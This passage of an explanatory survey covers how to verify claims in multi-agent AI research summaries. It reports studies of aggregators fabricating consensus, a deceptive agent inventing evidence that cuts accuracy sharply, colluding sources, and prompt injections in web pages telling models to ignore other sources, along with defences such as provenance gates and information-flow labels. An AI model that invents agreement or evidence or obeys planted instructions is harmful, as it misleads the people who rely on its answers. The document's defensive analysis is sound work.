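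Searching again takes longer, but it is the only repair that can supply missing evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3 32B small tables with one value missing. Bronder warned the model in the instructions that the value was unknown, and the model could look it up with one call. In 33 of 512 responses, the model gave a definite answer that the visible values didn't support. Bronder replayed each of these responses from the point where the model had answered. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when it received a value that undermined the answer, and kept its answer in all 33 when the value confirmed it. When it received an equally long reply that contained no information, it never corrected itself.

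In these artificial tasks, a lookup could always settle the question, but a web search often can't. A second model, Gemma 4, never made the error. The result still suggests that asking a model to try again achieves little unless the request contains new information.

A specific error message can provide some of that information. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had models explain credit card recommendations that ordinary software had computed. A program rejected claims with unknown IDs, names or numbers, or with the wrong type of evidence, and returned them once with the errors listed. The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet's average number of approved claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so its share rose because it made fewer claims. A second attempt gave Sonnet no clear gain. These figures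 don't measure whether the claims were true, because the checks were purely formal. For example, "2400.0" failed where the data had "2400.00".

### The Active Provenance Gate

Summaries of debates are prone to fabricated consensus, meaning they report an agreement that the agents never reached. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) built the Active Provenance Gate to prevent this. They tested it on 90 simulated debates in which a crisis committee had to divide a fixed budget while conflicting data pushed it towards deadlock.

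After each debate, software froze the record. Gemini 3 Flash drafted a joint recommendation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the record entailed each sentence. The score is

provenance fidelity = (sentences that the record entails) / (all sentences in the draft)

The gate rejected any draft that scored below 0.95, even if the judging model had approved it overall. The aggregator then received the unsupported sentences with an instruction to remove or neutralise them. It had three attempts in all. If the last one failed, the system instead published a "divergence report" listing the unresolved claims and the sources that seemed to conflict.

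| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average support, first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average support, last draft | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Drafts withheld | 75.0% | 60.0% |

The attempts at repair more than doubled the average support, but this average combines two very different groups. Under high conflict, a quarter of the drafts scored at least 0.95, so the average for the rest can't have been higher than

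(0.617 − 0.25 × 0.95) / 0.75 ≈ 0.51

Under low conflict, the same calculation gives 0.34. So about half to two thirds of the sentences in the withheld drafts still had no support after three attempts. More attempts might not have helped, since Masłowski and Chudziak observed that drafts that failed after two hints usually alternated between the same faults.

The low-conflict results are hard to explain. According to the paper, a conventional summariser works as intended when conflict is mild, yet the first drafts scored even lower under low conflict than under high conflict. Either the drafts were poor or the judge was too strict, and the paper has no human labels that could show which.

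When the repairs succeeded, the text kept 97.3% of its length. Masłowski and Chudziak interpret this as evidence that the aggregator had rebuilt its sentences around the evidence. But the aggregator may instead have made the sentences too vague to fail the check, since its instruction allowed it to neutralise a claim.

The experiment's prompt also made fabricated consensus more likely, because it pressed the aggregator for a consensus and offered no way to report that the agents disagreed. The researchers chose this to imitate decisions under time pressure. They didn't test allowing the answer "the committee did not agree", which might have prevented many of the bad drafts with almost no extra effort.

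The frozen record also included the agents' own messages. Including them is reasonable for checking what a committee agreed on, but in a research system it would mean that note B counts as support for the claim of lasting gains.

### Why the writer shouldn't check its own work

In a separate test, Masłowski and Chudziak used Gemini 3 Flash as both writer and checker. It approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the same texts, it gave them an average support of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the drafts in which the positions couldn't be reconciled.

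The 85.6% figure is weakly supported because the reference judgement also came from a model. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge that this makes the measurement partly circular and that it needs checking against human labels. They describe the test as 30 runs, but no whole number out of 30 gives 85.6%, so it is unclear what they counted. The stronger checker also comes from the same model family as the writer, so its better results may come from greater ability rather than independence.

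Other studies give better evidence for using an independent checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong answers when checking their own work or that of models in the same family, and that the bias grew with the similarity between the checker and the model that wrote the answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. On average, they favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong.

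Self-preference bias seems to depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little of it when models decided whether to accept a correction that a program had already verified. A model judging whether a page supports a sentence has no such verification to rely on, so using a checker from a different company is safer.

### What readers made of the withheld answers

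Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people the debate records with two reports on each, one from an ordinary summariser and one from the gate. Two thirds of them found the ordinary summary more fluent and diplomatic. In a case of severe deadlock, 75.8% judged the gate's divergence report more faithful to the evidence. Their average trust rating was 3.27 out of 5 for that report and 2.45 for the ordinary summariser's invented compromise, a statistically significant difference. In another case, about allocating energy, they trusted the two reports about equally.

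So a system that admits failure doesn't necessarily lose its readers' trust. But the participants were a convenience sample, mostly students and graduates in technical fields, and the clear preference comes from a single case. The participants could also see from the debate record that the compromise was invented. The farmer, who has only the answer, might well choose the more fluent one.

### Rules for the claims that matter

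A threshold of 0.95 lets a draft of 20 sentences pass with one unsupported sentence, and a draft of 200 sentences pass with ten. If one of the ten is the claim that the gains last for years, the farmer may spend money because of it. Padding also helps a draft pass. A draft with one unsupported sentence out of ten scores 0.90 and fails, but if the aggregator adds ten well-sourced sentences about the history of wheat, the draft scores 0.95 and passes.

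The threshold can also block good drafts. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences, a flawless draft of 20 sentences passes only when the checker flags at most one. Assuming its errors are independent, the probability of this is

0.9^20 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 ≈ 0.39

The gate would therefore reject 61% of flawless drafts on the first attempt. For flawless drafts of 200 sentences, it would reject about 99%.

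Important claims therefore need their own rule. Before the check, the developer decides which kinds of claim could change what a reader does, such as the size of the gain, how long it lasts and where it applies. Each of these needs a passage that fully supports it, however well the rest of the draft scores. For minor claims, a label may be enough. Agreement between two checkers is a useful extra condition. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests, when two models from different companies were both highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time. This settled only a fifth of the claims, so the rest would need a third checker or a person.

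The system should also withhold individual claims, where it can, rather than the whole draft. If it rejects the whole draft because the claim that the gains last is unsupported, the farmer won't see the 4% gain either, even though a trial supports it. If he had asked only how long the gains last, the system should have reported that it found no evidence and listed the pages it searched.

A draft with a perfect score can still be incomplete. If the aggregator leaves out the test on sandy soil, every remaining sentence can still have full support. Software can catch this by going through the records marked as contested and confirming that the draft mentions each conflict. Dissent lost while the agents conferred may not be in any record, so software should also compare the records with the list of opened pages.

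## Defending against planted claims and repeated sources

Checking a claim against its source can't reveal that the source is false. Suppose the wheat additive's manufacturer publishes an article under an invented agronomist's name, claiming that the gains last several seasons. An agent reads it and writes note B, this time citing the article. The claim record is now complete, the quotation is on the saved page, and the passage fully supports the claim.

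A farmer who saw the article might notice that it is on a shop's website and discount it, and a filter could reject pages from known sellers. Both checks depend on knowing who published the claim, which the aggregator's phrase "with gains that last for years" no longer shows. The claim also seems more credible to the aggregator, because it arrives as a note from another agent in the same system and not as an advertisement.

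Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, compare merged answers with ordinary lists of search results. A manipulative page takes up only its own entry in a list, but it can change the whole text of a merged answer, however low the search engine ranked it. Some pages also contain prompt injections, which are passages written as instructions to the model, for example to ignore the other sources.

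### One deceptive contributor

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measures how much damage one dishonest agent can do in a Mixture-of-Agents system with two layers of three agents followed by an aggregator. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of everyday instructions, the system scored 49.2% when all the agents were honest. When one agent in the second layer argued for the opposite conclusion and could invent evidence, the score fell to 37.9%, about the same as the aggregator's model alone (38.1%).

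The other test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator never saw the passages, so it depended on the other agents' arguments, much as a research aggregator depends on notes. In the worst case, each agent had only part of the passage, and one deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The aggregator's model got 37.9% with no help.

Deception did less harm in other versions of the test. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator and the full passage available to all the other agents, one deceptive agent lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. A mistaken agent, which the researchers had told that a wrong answer was correct, lowered it only to 96.4%. Using a larger aggregator reduced the harm from deception on the passages but not on AlpacaEval. The honest agents knew the correct answers from the start, which no real research agent does, and all the models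 date from 2024.

Wolf and colleagues also removed the deceptive agent. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though the aggregator lost the part of the passage that only that agent had. It is hard to know which agent to remove, however. They tried four defences that don't require the correct answers.

| Defence | What it does | Passage questions | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents honest | – | 92% | 49.2% |
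| One deceptive agent, no defence | – | 44% | 37.9% |
| Cluster & Prompt | sorts the agents' texts into two groups by similarity and shows the aggregator the grouping | 55% | – |
| Dropout & Vote | has the aggregator answer from every possible subset of the texts, then takes the commonest answer | 61% | – |
| Dropout & Cluster | does the same, but groups the answers by similarity and merges the larger group | 80% | 50.1% |
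| Cluster & Filter | groups the agents' texts and deletes the smaller group | 82% | 50.2% |

Voting may have performed poorly because the deceptive agent contributes to most of the votes. Three texts form seven non-empty subsets, and each text appears in four of them.

Cluster & Filter needs little computation and performed best, but it is risky for research. Sorting three different texts into two groups always leaves one alone, so the filter deletes one of the three even when all of them are honest. Given notes A, C and D, it would probably delete D, the sandy-soil test. If two of the three notes came from the manufacturer, it would probably delete the honest one. The filter uses similarity as a substitute for evidence, which works only while dishonest agents are in the minority and honest agents agree.

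### Three reports from one trial

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks when the sources aren't independent. For independent reports, Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × L_1 × L_2 × … × L_n

where L is the probability of a report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the farmer starts with even odds on the 4% gain, and he reads three reports of it, each three times likelier if the claim is true. The odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%.

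But the magazine in note C took its figure from trial [1]. Suppose the third report is a seed merchant's blog that copied the magazine. Once the trial had reported a 4% gain, the magazine and the blog would have printed the figure whether or not it was true. Each contributes a factor of 1, so the odds are 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the claim is true. The claim has a 25% chance of being false, seven times what the farmer would think if he counted all three reports as independent.

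A report can also be partly independent. If the magazine's reporter had visited the plots and spoken to the growers, her article might multiply the odds by 1.5, bringing them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%.

So software should count distinct origins rather than citations. It can use the source field of each claim record to group magazine [2] with trial [1] under one origin. If a page doesn't name its source, sharing an unusual figure, wording or a research team with another page suggests a common origin. But independent sources can also match. If two separate trials each found a gain of about 4%, the probability should be 90% (odds of 9 to 1), but a program that treated matching figures as copies would leave it at 75%. When the origin is unclear, the system can report a range, such as "one to three independent sources".

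Copying a false report onto more websites takes much less work than running more trials, so a system that favors claims with more citations makes it easier to plant false claims deliberately.

### How scientists did the same without AI

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how a medical claim became accepted. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations they used, then followed every chain of citations from paper to paper. He found 220,553 chains supporting the claim.

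Only ten papers had directly relevant experimental data. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to such data. Two of these four probably reported mostly the same results without citing each other. The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim and received the remaining 6%. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical tissue section has thousands of fibres.

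Most readers met the claim through reviews. Four review papers by one research group lay on 95% of the citation chains, and none of the four contained new data. Greenberg calls this growth through papers without data "amplification". By 2007, the claim had 636 supportive citations and 21 critical ones. A program that counted citations would have reported overwhelming agreement, but counting origins would have shown one laboratory on one side and at least three on the other.

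Claims also changed as they were cited. One paper had proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come first. Another study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three papers cited it as confirming the claim, and over ten years those citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations.

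Greenberg then built a simulated network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities by the same measure used to identify the original four. This supports his view that leaving out contrary evidence caused much of the distortion, though the simulation can't show what scientists would have believed.

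He chose one claim, so his study doesn't show how common the pattern is, but others have found signs of it elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports that surgeons who believed in an operation cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, looking for citation chains that ended at a paper that gave no source for the claim or didn't make it at all.

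*Micropublications* proposes that papers cite single claims instead of whole papers, so that a program could follow each claim back to the data. An AI system that keeps claim records can do this for its own notes. To trace a claim in the magazine's article, an agent has to open the trial behind it, so a useful rule is to have agents follow important figures to their original source before counting sources.

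### Scoring sources by how they agree

Jiang and colleagues propose Truthful Text Summarization, a five-step method meant to reward only agreement that carries information.

1. Software divides the retrieved sources at random into two groups.
2. A model summarises each group and splits the summary into claims. The claims from one group serve to judge the sources in the other, so no source can influence the claims used to judge it.
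3. A model reads each source and records whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
4. Software scores each source by comparing its positions with those of the other sources.
5. Software removes the sources that score below a threshold, and a model writes a new summary from the rest.

The fourth step is the important one. For source *i*, another source *j* and a claim *k*, the score is

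σ = S(r_ik, r_jk) − S(r_il, r_jm)

Here r_ik is the position of source *i* on claim *k*, and *l* and *m* are two other claims. S is 1 when both sources take the same position, and 0 when they differ or either is silent. The first term adds the two sources' agreement on the same claim, and the second subtracts their agreement on unrelated claims. If two sources both contradict every claim, both terms are 1, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A source's final score is the average over all claims and all other sources.

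If a source's behaviour is the same across claims, the expected score for a pair is

E[σ] = 2π(1 − π) × α_i α_j × η_i η_j

π is the share of claims that are true and α is the share on which a source takes a position. η is how often a source supports true claims minus how often it supports false ones, so it is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one whose positions have nothing to do with the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a source gets its highest expected score by reporting honestly.

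They tested the method on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and ClashEval, a test of how models handle false documents. Each question had seven sources. Four gave the right answer in full, one gave it very briefly, and two gave the same wrong answer, one as a convincing article and one with prompt injections added. A smaller test used real web pages that disagreed, with prompt injections added to one inaccurate page per question. The table gives the share of correct answers.

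| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval | Real web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% | 46.3% |
| Instruction to keep only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| Keeping only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% | 65.9% |

The ordinary summary was usually wrong even though five of the seven sources had the right answer. The summariser was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and stronger models may be better at ignoring planted instructions. Removing the bad sources before the final model reads them still seems safer, because the planted instructions then never reach it. The method cost about seven cents per question.

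The result on real pages is much less certain. The set had 43 questions, but the percentages fit 41 scored answers, with 27 correct for the method and 19 for the ordinary summary. The method gave the page with injections a low average score (0.021), but the source that was false without containing injections scored 0.047, almost as high as the lowest-scoring truthful source (0.049).

Short sources also score low, because a source that takes a position on few claims has a low α. In the main tests, the short but correct source averaged 0.039 and 0.053, below the threshold of 0.06. The one-page report of the sandy-soil test could fall below it for the same reason. Contradicting the other sources would lower its score further, although a claim that no other source mentions counts as neutral.

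### What happens when sources collude

Jiang and colleagues also tested collusion, with four sources that contradicted every claim, one that contained prompt injections, and two or three honest ones (the paper gives both numbers). A rule that rewards agreement with the majority scored the four colluders at about 0.93 and the honest sources below zero, and got only 9.5% of the answers right. Truthful Text Summarization scored the colluders at almost exactly zero and got 74.2% of the answers right.

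For this test, however, the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01. The honest sources averaged only 0.03, because most of their peers carried no information, so the usual threshold would have removed most of them too. A developer can't know in advance which threshold will work against an attack.

Colluders who all contradict everything are also the easiest kind for this formula to catch. Sources that share a specific false story are harder. If two of them are always wrong in the same way, then η_i η_j = (−1)(−1) = 1, and they earn as much from each other as two honest sources do. Suppose half the claims are true, every source takes a position on all of them, three sources are always right and five repeat one false story. The expected scores are

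honest source: (2 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ −0.21

false source: (4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ +0.07

Only the false sources pass the 0.06 threshold. The method assumes that the other sources are informative on average, which excludes this case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources agree and one contradicts them, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the one, so they suggest adding weights for a source's reputation.

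Copying causes the same problem even when sources don't collude. The proof assumes that sources err independently, and Jiang and colleagues advise removing near-duplicates first. Removing them would catch a reprinted article but might miss a magazine that describes a trial in its own words. Their experiments don't test this, because the four full-length honest sources, which received the four highest scores, were all rewrites of one reference passage in different styles. For the wheat question, the trial, the magazine and the blog would raise one another's scores.

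A developer can reduce the influence of repeated sources by grouping sources by origin before scoring and giving each group one vote. Another defence against poisoned pages, cited by Jiang and colleagues, limits how much each passage can affect the answer. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only against a limited number of bad passages.

### Labels that software carries along

A different approach is to decide how far to trust each source before any model reads it, and to have software keep that decision attached to the data. This decades-old method from computer security is called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

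Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. When a step combines *x* and *y* into *z*, software sets

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two, so T ⊔ U = U. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending an email, software checks the labels. If an untrusted web page was in the text from which the model chose to send the email, the software blocks it. The model can't talk its way past this rule, because ordinary code enforces it.

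On AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents, FIDES stopped every prompt injection when the right policies were in force. With the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. These results cover only the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so by default FIDES would let the farmer read the manufacturer's claim without a warning, though their design allows a check on replies. *SPA* (2026) describes a later system that also keeps labels on stored data between requests and checks every item against a policy before displaying it.

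### When everything becomes untrusted

The combining rule is safe because it never makes data look more trustworthy than its worst input. But it quickly stops being informative. If 5% of pages are untrusted and an aggregator reads notes from 30 pages chosen independently, the probability that its whole answer is untrusted is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79

The problem is often worse in practice, because Costa and colleagues give public web search as an example of an untrusted source. Under that rule, nearly every research report would be untrusted from the start, and the farmer would learn nothing from the label.

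Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated it without language models. The simulation tracked labels for sensitive data, which spread by the same rule, through groups of agents connected in different ways. The labels spread further when agents had to pass material through one another. With five agents and four sensitive steps out of twenty, routing everything through a central orchestrator raised the share of labelled steps by about five percentage points compared with direct contact. Linking every pair of agents directly avoided this increase, but the number of links to monitor grows from 10 for five agents to 190 for twenty.

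Keeping the sensitive steps in a few agents also helped, so a developer could give some agents access to the open web and limit others to a vetted collection. Gregory and colleagues conclude that layout alone can't prevent the creep. This is clearly true for an aggregator, which has to read everything.

FIDES has two ways to slow it down. It can label separate fields of a record, and it can hide untrusted text in a variable that the main model refers to by name without reading. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the hidden text and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. This is called the Dual LLM pattern, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL as another system that uses it. A yes-or-no answer can't carry an instruction to the main model, but it can still be false. If the farmer asks whether the gains last, one false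 "yes" from the manufacturer's article is enough to mislead him.

Other researchers want to label an answer only with the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe one method that finds the influential messages and has the model answer again from those alone. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much a slight change to a stretch of the input would change the output. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that tracking labels through a language model remains an open problem, and for now the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of everything the model read.

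### One label per claim

The practical solution for the farmer is to label each claim by its sources. The 4% gain would be labeled as coming from a trial, the sandy-soil result from a field test, and the claim of lasting gains from an unknown website. If 5% of pages are untrusted, a claim that rests on two pages has about a 10% chance of getting an untrusted label, compared with 79% for the whole answer.

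The label can also be more specific than "trusted" or "untrusted". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling text by the website it came from. Costa and colleagues describe a version in which the label is the set of everyone who could have written the data, and combining data joins their sets. In the wheat case, note A would carry {trial [1]} and note C {trial [1], magazine [2]}. The shared trial would show that the notes aren't independent, so these labels would help against both planted claims and double counting.

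A claim's label is reliable only if software controls what the model reads while writing that claim. If all the notes are in the prompt, a hidden instruction in the manufacturer's article could change the sentence about the trial, which would still carry the trial's label. To rule this out, the system has to write each sentence in a separate call that contains only the passages for that claim, as in the strict form of selecting passages first. A conclusion drawn from two findings takes the labels of both. A final model that polishes the whole report would read everything again, so every sentence would have to take the least trusted label. Sentences with high-trust labels should therefore go to the reader without that step.

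The labels record someone's decision about a source, so they don't guarantee that a claim is true. Even a respected journal can publish a bad trial. Deleting every untrusted claim would throw away good evidence, because an unknown website may have the only ten-year test.

Labels on text also don't show every way a planted page can affect an answer. Suppose an agent reads the manufacturer's article, decides that the question is settled, and never searches for tests on sandy soil. The article can change the answer this way even if none of its words appear there. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so it doesn't cover this case. *SPA* marks steps that depend on a decision made from untrusted data, but in open web research that would be almost every later step. A simpler precaution is to choose some searches before any agent reads a page, including at least one for evidence against the claim,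 and to run them whatever the first pages contain.

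## Showing readers what each claim rests on

Readers can't see claim records and trust labels unless the answer displays them. If the farmer reads only "with gains that last for years [1][2]", he can't tell that note B's source field is empty.

To judge a claim quickly, the reader needs its support status and the exact source passage, so he can compare the claim with the passage without searching a whole page. He also needs to know that the sandy-soil test disagrees and that [1] and [2] aren't independent sources.

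### Do readers open the sources?

Most products show numbered links, which protect readers only if they open them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people hovered over or clicked on references in a user study of several chatbots. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high, even with systems whose references were less accurate, and participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references.

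Self-reported click rates are a little higher. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a much lower figure from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents say they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. But the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, so many of the rest may have had no links to click.

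Readers who check a claim may not get independent confirmation. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Copilot in Microsoft's browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants did not feel they had to open them. Those who checked facts often went to the same sources as Copilot. A farmer who did this would see the 4% again in the magazine and feel reassured.

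### Do more citations help?

*Search Arena* (2025) collected people's preferences between answers from models with web search and found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations (a statistically significant coefficient of 0.209 in its preference model). It also found that reasoning models cite fewer sources, which it links to their filtering out irrelevant content. Tuning a system on such preferences could therefore penalise that filtering.

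*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who saw sources beside an AI answer were more confident in their own responses. This added confidence would be fine if it depended on what the sources contained.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how references affect people's ratings of AI answers. Their 4,927 participants, who were representative of US adults, read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Some participants saw references with the answers and others didn't. For those who did, the researchers randomly used either valid references or invented and broken ones.

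In Li and Aral's study, references raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and it made no difference whether the references were valid. They designed the references to be separate from the answer's content, so better information can't explain the effect.

The effect was significant for only three of the nine questions (jobs and AI, police oversight, and inflation), and it was stronger among people with less education. With nearly 5,000 participants, even a small effect can be statistically significant. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so links do prompt some checking, but they also increase trust among people who never check.

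Earlier research had found such citations unreliable. Li and Aral list a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang among audits noting that AI search is prone to errors. This is a problem for the developer because the wheat sentence with two bad citations may well persuade more readers than an honest sentence with none. A further citation is worth including if it adds an independent origin or a passage that supports another part of the claim, but a long list isn't evidence of either.

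### What journalists found when they checked

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists do the checking that most readers skip. The journalists, at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, rated 2,709 answers to 30 core questions about the news. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

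*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. Its rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, an average of about 18% for those three.

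The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but don't support the claims. For an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Flemish broadcaster VRT, including articles on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. In another answer, it listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in the text. Some of the journalists thought such lists create a false impression of quality, which fits Li and Aral's results.

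The figures need careful reading. The raters worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content, and every question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The products tested are also more than a year old. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues had fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one.

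A Polish press research company repeated the study with 60 questions for each of three assistants and presented its results in January 2026. In *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, Markowska (2026) reports significant issues in 46% of answers, sourcing problems in 27% and accuracy problems in 19%, and calls the results close to the EBU's. The agreement on sourcing is doubtful, however, because the Polish table's only entry for Gemini is "no sources", and 27% matches the average of the other two assistants. The EBU counts an answer without sources as a significant sourcing issue. If none of Gemini's answers had sources, the overall sourcing figure under the EBU's rule would be about 52%.

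The EBU doesn't seem to have published a later round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures.

### A polished report with 45 references

Professional readers can miss bad references too. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer experience and AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, found that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 references accurately pointed to real sources.

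Press accounts differ on how bad the other 40 references were. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* calls 40 of the 45 citation titles fake. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI* more usefully separates them into 28 references that had a reworded title or an invented component but belonged to a real source, and 12 that were too vague or flawed to judge. None of these counts measures whether the sources support KPMG's claims, so even the five accurate references might fail a test of citation precision.

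The text also contained false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four disputed the claims, and the Financial Times confirmed the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*.

GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, so it gains from publicising such cases. Nobody has shown that an aggregator caused the errors. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system KPMG may have used, and how far it relied on AI at all, remain unconfirmed. The case is better evidence about review than about the origin of the errors. If a reviewer had picked two references at random, the probability of finding at least one that GPTZero faulted would have been

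1 − (5/45) × (4/44) ≈ 0.99

A lenient reviewer might have accepted a reworded title, but it is hard to believe that anyone checked many of the references against their sources.

Experts may often leave references unchecked. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers and found that 23 didn't thoroughly check references and 24 had never suspected a fake one. GPTZero has also reported more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). A developer who relies on an expert to catch what the checker missed should give that expert the source passages, because an expert given only a list of references may not open them.

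### Do hedges and warnings work?

Readers react to plain words of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

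The gap between the top and bottom rows is very large. The middle rows are less reliable, since all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Still, "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" mean almost the same thing and are 28 points apart. If each model chooses its own hedges, readers will get inconsistent signals of confidence, so a small fixed vocabulary is safer.

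Hedges help most when they match the model's actual confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and how well people and the model could tell right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's confidence. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate, which is a reason not to pad a weak claim with background.

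A model can assign high confidence to a claim that has no source, so a confidence score can't replace the evidence in the claim record. The hedging in a research answer should reflect that evidence.

The case against warnings is that people ignore them or that they spoil a useful answer, and Li and Aral have evidence for both. Some participants saw Google's general explanation of how AI search works and what the pros and cons of AI search are. The explanation had no effect on trust on average, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it.

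Other participants saw orange highlighting where the model's confidence was supposedly low, and some of them also saw green where it was supposedly high. Both versions lowered trust, though orange alone lowered it more. Participants who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results. Highlighting doubtful text to make readers check it may therefore have the opposite effect. The highlighting was unrelated to the quality of the information, so the study can't show whether accurate warnings would have steered people away from the wrong claims.

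Readers' background knowledge also affects how they use explanations. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared a better and a worse answer to the same question and didn't always trust the better one more. Some ignored the accompanying explanations because they felt they knew the topic. An experienced farmer might skip a warning for the same reason.

Automatic checkers' errors make frequent warnings worse. At its ExpertQA error rates, the combined checker would flag 12 unsupported sentences and 32 supported ones in the 100-sentence draft used earlier to compare checkers. About three in four warnings would be false alarms, and readers would learn to ignore them. By contrast, software can tell directly from the record that the source behind note B is missing. Visible labels should be for such facts and for the few claims that could change what the reader does. Less certain verdicts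 can go to a human reviewer.

### Comparing the displays

| Display | Effort for the reader | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered links | open the page and search for the passage | taking the number itself as support |
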